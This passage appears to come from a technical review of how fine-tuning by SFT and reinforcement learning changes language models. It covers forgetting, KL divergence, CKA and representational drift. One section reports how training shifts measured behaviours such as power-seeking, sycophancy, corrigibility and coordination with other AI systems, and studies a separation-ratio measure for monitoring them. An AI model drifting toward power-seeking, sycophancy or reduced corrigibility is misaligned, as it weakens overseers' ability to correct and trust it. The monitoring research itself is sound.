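Shenfeld and colleagues compared how well different measures predict forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with SFT or reinforcement learning, under dozens of settings, and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept far more of their old abilities. The CKNNA scores given earlier, 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, come from models matched on new-task accuracy.

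Comparing many predictors takes more training runs than is practical with a language model, so they used a small image network. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, and then trained further on the digits alone. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to the results and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

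| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Outputs | Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Outputs | Total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs | Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Weights | Euclidean distance, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights | Largest singular value of the change | 0.58 |
| Weights | Sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations | Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
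| Activations | Sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

Forward KL divergence is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) ln(π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)),

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the sum runs over possible answers y. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over prompts x from the new task, so measuring it requires no data from the old tasks. They give no R² for update sparsity or rank.

In the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. The ranking of the other measures therefore comes from the image network. The table also leaves out CKA and CKNNA, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.56 doesn't show how well local similarity predicts forgetting. The activation measures tested are plain distances, which change when the activations are rotated or rescaled.

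Two further experiments suggest that the outputs a model learns matter more than the training algorithm. For the image network, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence from the original network. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

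Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute the difference to training on the model's own current answers. Most runs without a penalty on KL divergence from the original model gave a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting, so the penalty was not a major cause. SFT on correct answers from the original model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but SFT on new answers the model wrote at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially.

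*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests why divergence on the new task might fail to predict forgetting. It proves that KL divergence on the old task's prompts bounds forgetting. A standard inequality gives a simple bound of this kind. If rewards range from 0 to B and the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers is K, the average reward can fall by at most B√(K/2). With B = 1 and K = 0.02, that is 0.1. According to the paper, keeping divergence small on the new task's prompts can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

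### Large gains with hardly any movement

*PRISM* measured weights, activations and abilities through midtraining and reinforcement learning. The table gives the size of the weight change relative to the original weights, the lowest CKA in any layer on grade-school mathematics prompts, and the pass rate on 200 harder problems from MATH-500. Several CKA values are approximate.

| Model | Stage | Weight change | Lowest CKA | Pass rate |
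|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | Midtraining | 17.5% | 0.63 | 16.9% to 75.5% |
| Granite-3.3 8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.03% | 0.9997 | 75.5% to 79.5% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Midtraining | 11.2% | 0.41 | 66.6% to 61.6% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.03% | 0.9993 | 61.6% to 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Midtraining | – | 0.78 | 2.6% to 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | – | 0.9996 | 43.1% to 64.6% |

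Across all three kinds of text, CKA stayed above 0.998 in every layer during reinforcement learning. Neither the weight change nor CKA predicts the gain in pass rate. In Nemotron-H, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 21 points while hardly changing the activations. Midtraining changed the activations a great deal and slightly lowered the pass rate.

Weight changes of almost the same size can also have very different results. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the Granite base model without midtraining, the weights changed by 0.04%, in the same kinds of matrix, but scores on competition mathematics stayed near zero. About 96% of the weights counted as unchanged with or without midtraining. This count includes any weight that changed by less than 1%, a tolerance wider than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values.

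*PRISM* concludes that reinforcement learning works within the representational geometry that midtraining created. The study used only 200 prompts of each kind, which inflates CKA, but not enough to explain scores this high. Even if the chance level were 0.41, the lowest score in the table, correcting for it would lower a score of 0.9993 only to about 0.9988.

The choice of text is a more serious limitation. The researchers averaged activations over mathematics questions, encyclopedia articles and web pages. But the trained models solve problems by writing a thousand or more tokens of reasoning after the question, and the scores don't cover activations during that reasoning. A better test would run both checkpoints on the same solutions and compare their activations token by token.

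A CKA this close to 1 can also make a change look smaller than it is. If training adds an unrelated disturbance spread evenly over all directions, a score of 0.9993 means the disturbance is about 2.6% as large as the normal variation between prompts. A disturbance of that size could easily matter in a long answer, because one different token changes the context for every token after it.

### Concept directions and behaviour

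A more specific activation measure tracked behaviour. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics or programming, using SFT, SFT with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, and RLVR. They then tested behaviours that the training had not targeted, such as refusing harmful requests. SFT changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points and RLVR by 1.53.

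For seven concepts, they collected pairs of examples that do and don't show the behaviour, and recorded activations at the last input token. They used the layer where the two groups were easiest to separate and computed

separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two groups. A ratio below 1 means that the groups have moved closer together. Across the trained checkpoints, the change in separation correlated with the change in behaviour for every concept:

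| Concept | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |

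This measure probably did well because it isolates one concept, is built from examples of the relevant behaviour, and uses activations from just before the model answers. A more general measure in the same study, the overall distance from the original activations, did worse. It kept growing during SFT even when behaviours such as sycophancy had partly returned to their original level.

The signs of the correlations are harder to interpret. Elcock and colleagues suggest that a negative correlation may mean that the direction represents the absence of a behaviour, or that the behavioural score is scaled in the opposite direction. Someone using the ratio for monitoring would therefore need behavioural tests to tell whether a falling ratio is good or bad for each concept.

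The correlations may also reflect general drift rather than changes specific to each behaviour. They pool checkpoints from different models and training methods, and SFT changed both activations and behaviour more than RLVR did. Many measures of how much SFT changed a model could therefore correlate with many of the behaviours it changed. Correlating the separation for refusal with power-seeking behaviour would help test this. If such mismatched pairs correlated as strongly as matched ones, the ratio would be measuring general drift. Each combination of model, method and dataset also had only one training run.

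Rotating the activations does not change the ratio, but scaling them does, so shrinking them all by 10% would lower every ratio to 0.9. In the toy network, the ratio for x1 stays at 1 after change B, although the output no longer depends on x1.

### Why the metrics disagree

Many of these metrics measure different things, so their results can differ without conflicting. For example, a layer can be important without having changed, as in the study by Li and colleagues. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) gives another example, using a direction that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones in Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on mazes. A probe alone would have suggested that little had changed, because the encoding transferred well to new conditions at both checkpoints. But the model's choices depended more on the direction after training. Removing it from the trained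 model reduced the difference between its actions after good and bad announcements by 19%.

Other disagreements arise because the scores ignore different things. Tsatsos found that safety directions had rotated by up to 35° while frozen probes worked about as well as before, because much of a rotation can have no effect on a probe's output. Shenfeld and colleagues measured a CKNNA of 0.56 after SFT, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured a CKA of at least about 0.94 in the largest model they examined. Both results could be accurate because the two scores compare different pairs of inputs, but the models and training data also differed.

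Averaging over the wrong prompts or positions can hide a change. This may have happened in *PRISM*. Laubrock found high CKA over the text being judged but often much lower CKA where the answer forms. Behavioural tests can also miss a change. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B to make its attention differ as much as possible between prompts with correctly labelled examples and prompts with shuffled labels. The distance between the attention patterns rose from 0.516 to 1.413, almost the maximum of √2, but the model did no better on a question-answering test with correct labels than with shuffled ones.

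He and Hu conclude that attention can become more sensitive to examples without the model making better use of them. But all four of their trained models had a gap near zero on the test behind this conclusion, so it could hardly have shown a difference between them. On an easier test with arbitrary labels, correct examples raised accuracy by 0.352 in the model with altered attention, 0.306 in the original model and 0.188 after ordinary fine-tuning. On that test, the model with the most sensitive attention also made the most use of the examples. But its accuracy fell from 0.371 to 0.279 on a four-option test of general knowledge, where guessing gives 0.25.

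Some disagreements can't be resolved because baselines are missing, as with the CKNNA of 0.94 after reinforcement learning. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports a better-controlled example, in which CKA across 150 prompts was lowest at the third-to-last layer. The pattern was nearly identical for paraphrased prompts and across three fine-tuning runs (r = 0.99 in both cases). The paper still classes this as correlational evidence, because finding the same location repeatedly only identifies a candidate for the cause.

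### Predicting behaviour without identifying a mechanism

Output divergence has an advantage in predicting forgetting because forgetting is a change in outputs. It also classifies the three changes to the toy network correctly. The output stays the same after changes A and C, and differs after change B unless x1 and x2 are always equal.

This works only because the toy network is so simple. Sun and Toneva's list-checking transformers were almost always right whether they sorted or counted. If training turned a sorting model into a counting model, its outputs would hardly change, even though it would be using a different mechanism. Conversely, a model that has learned to answer in German will give very different outputs from its base model on every English prompt, yet it may look up facts the same way as before.

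Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain mechanistically why a larger KL divergence on a new task disrupts old abilities. They suggest that interference between representations or limits on the network's capacity may be responsible. KL divergence can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to their answers.
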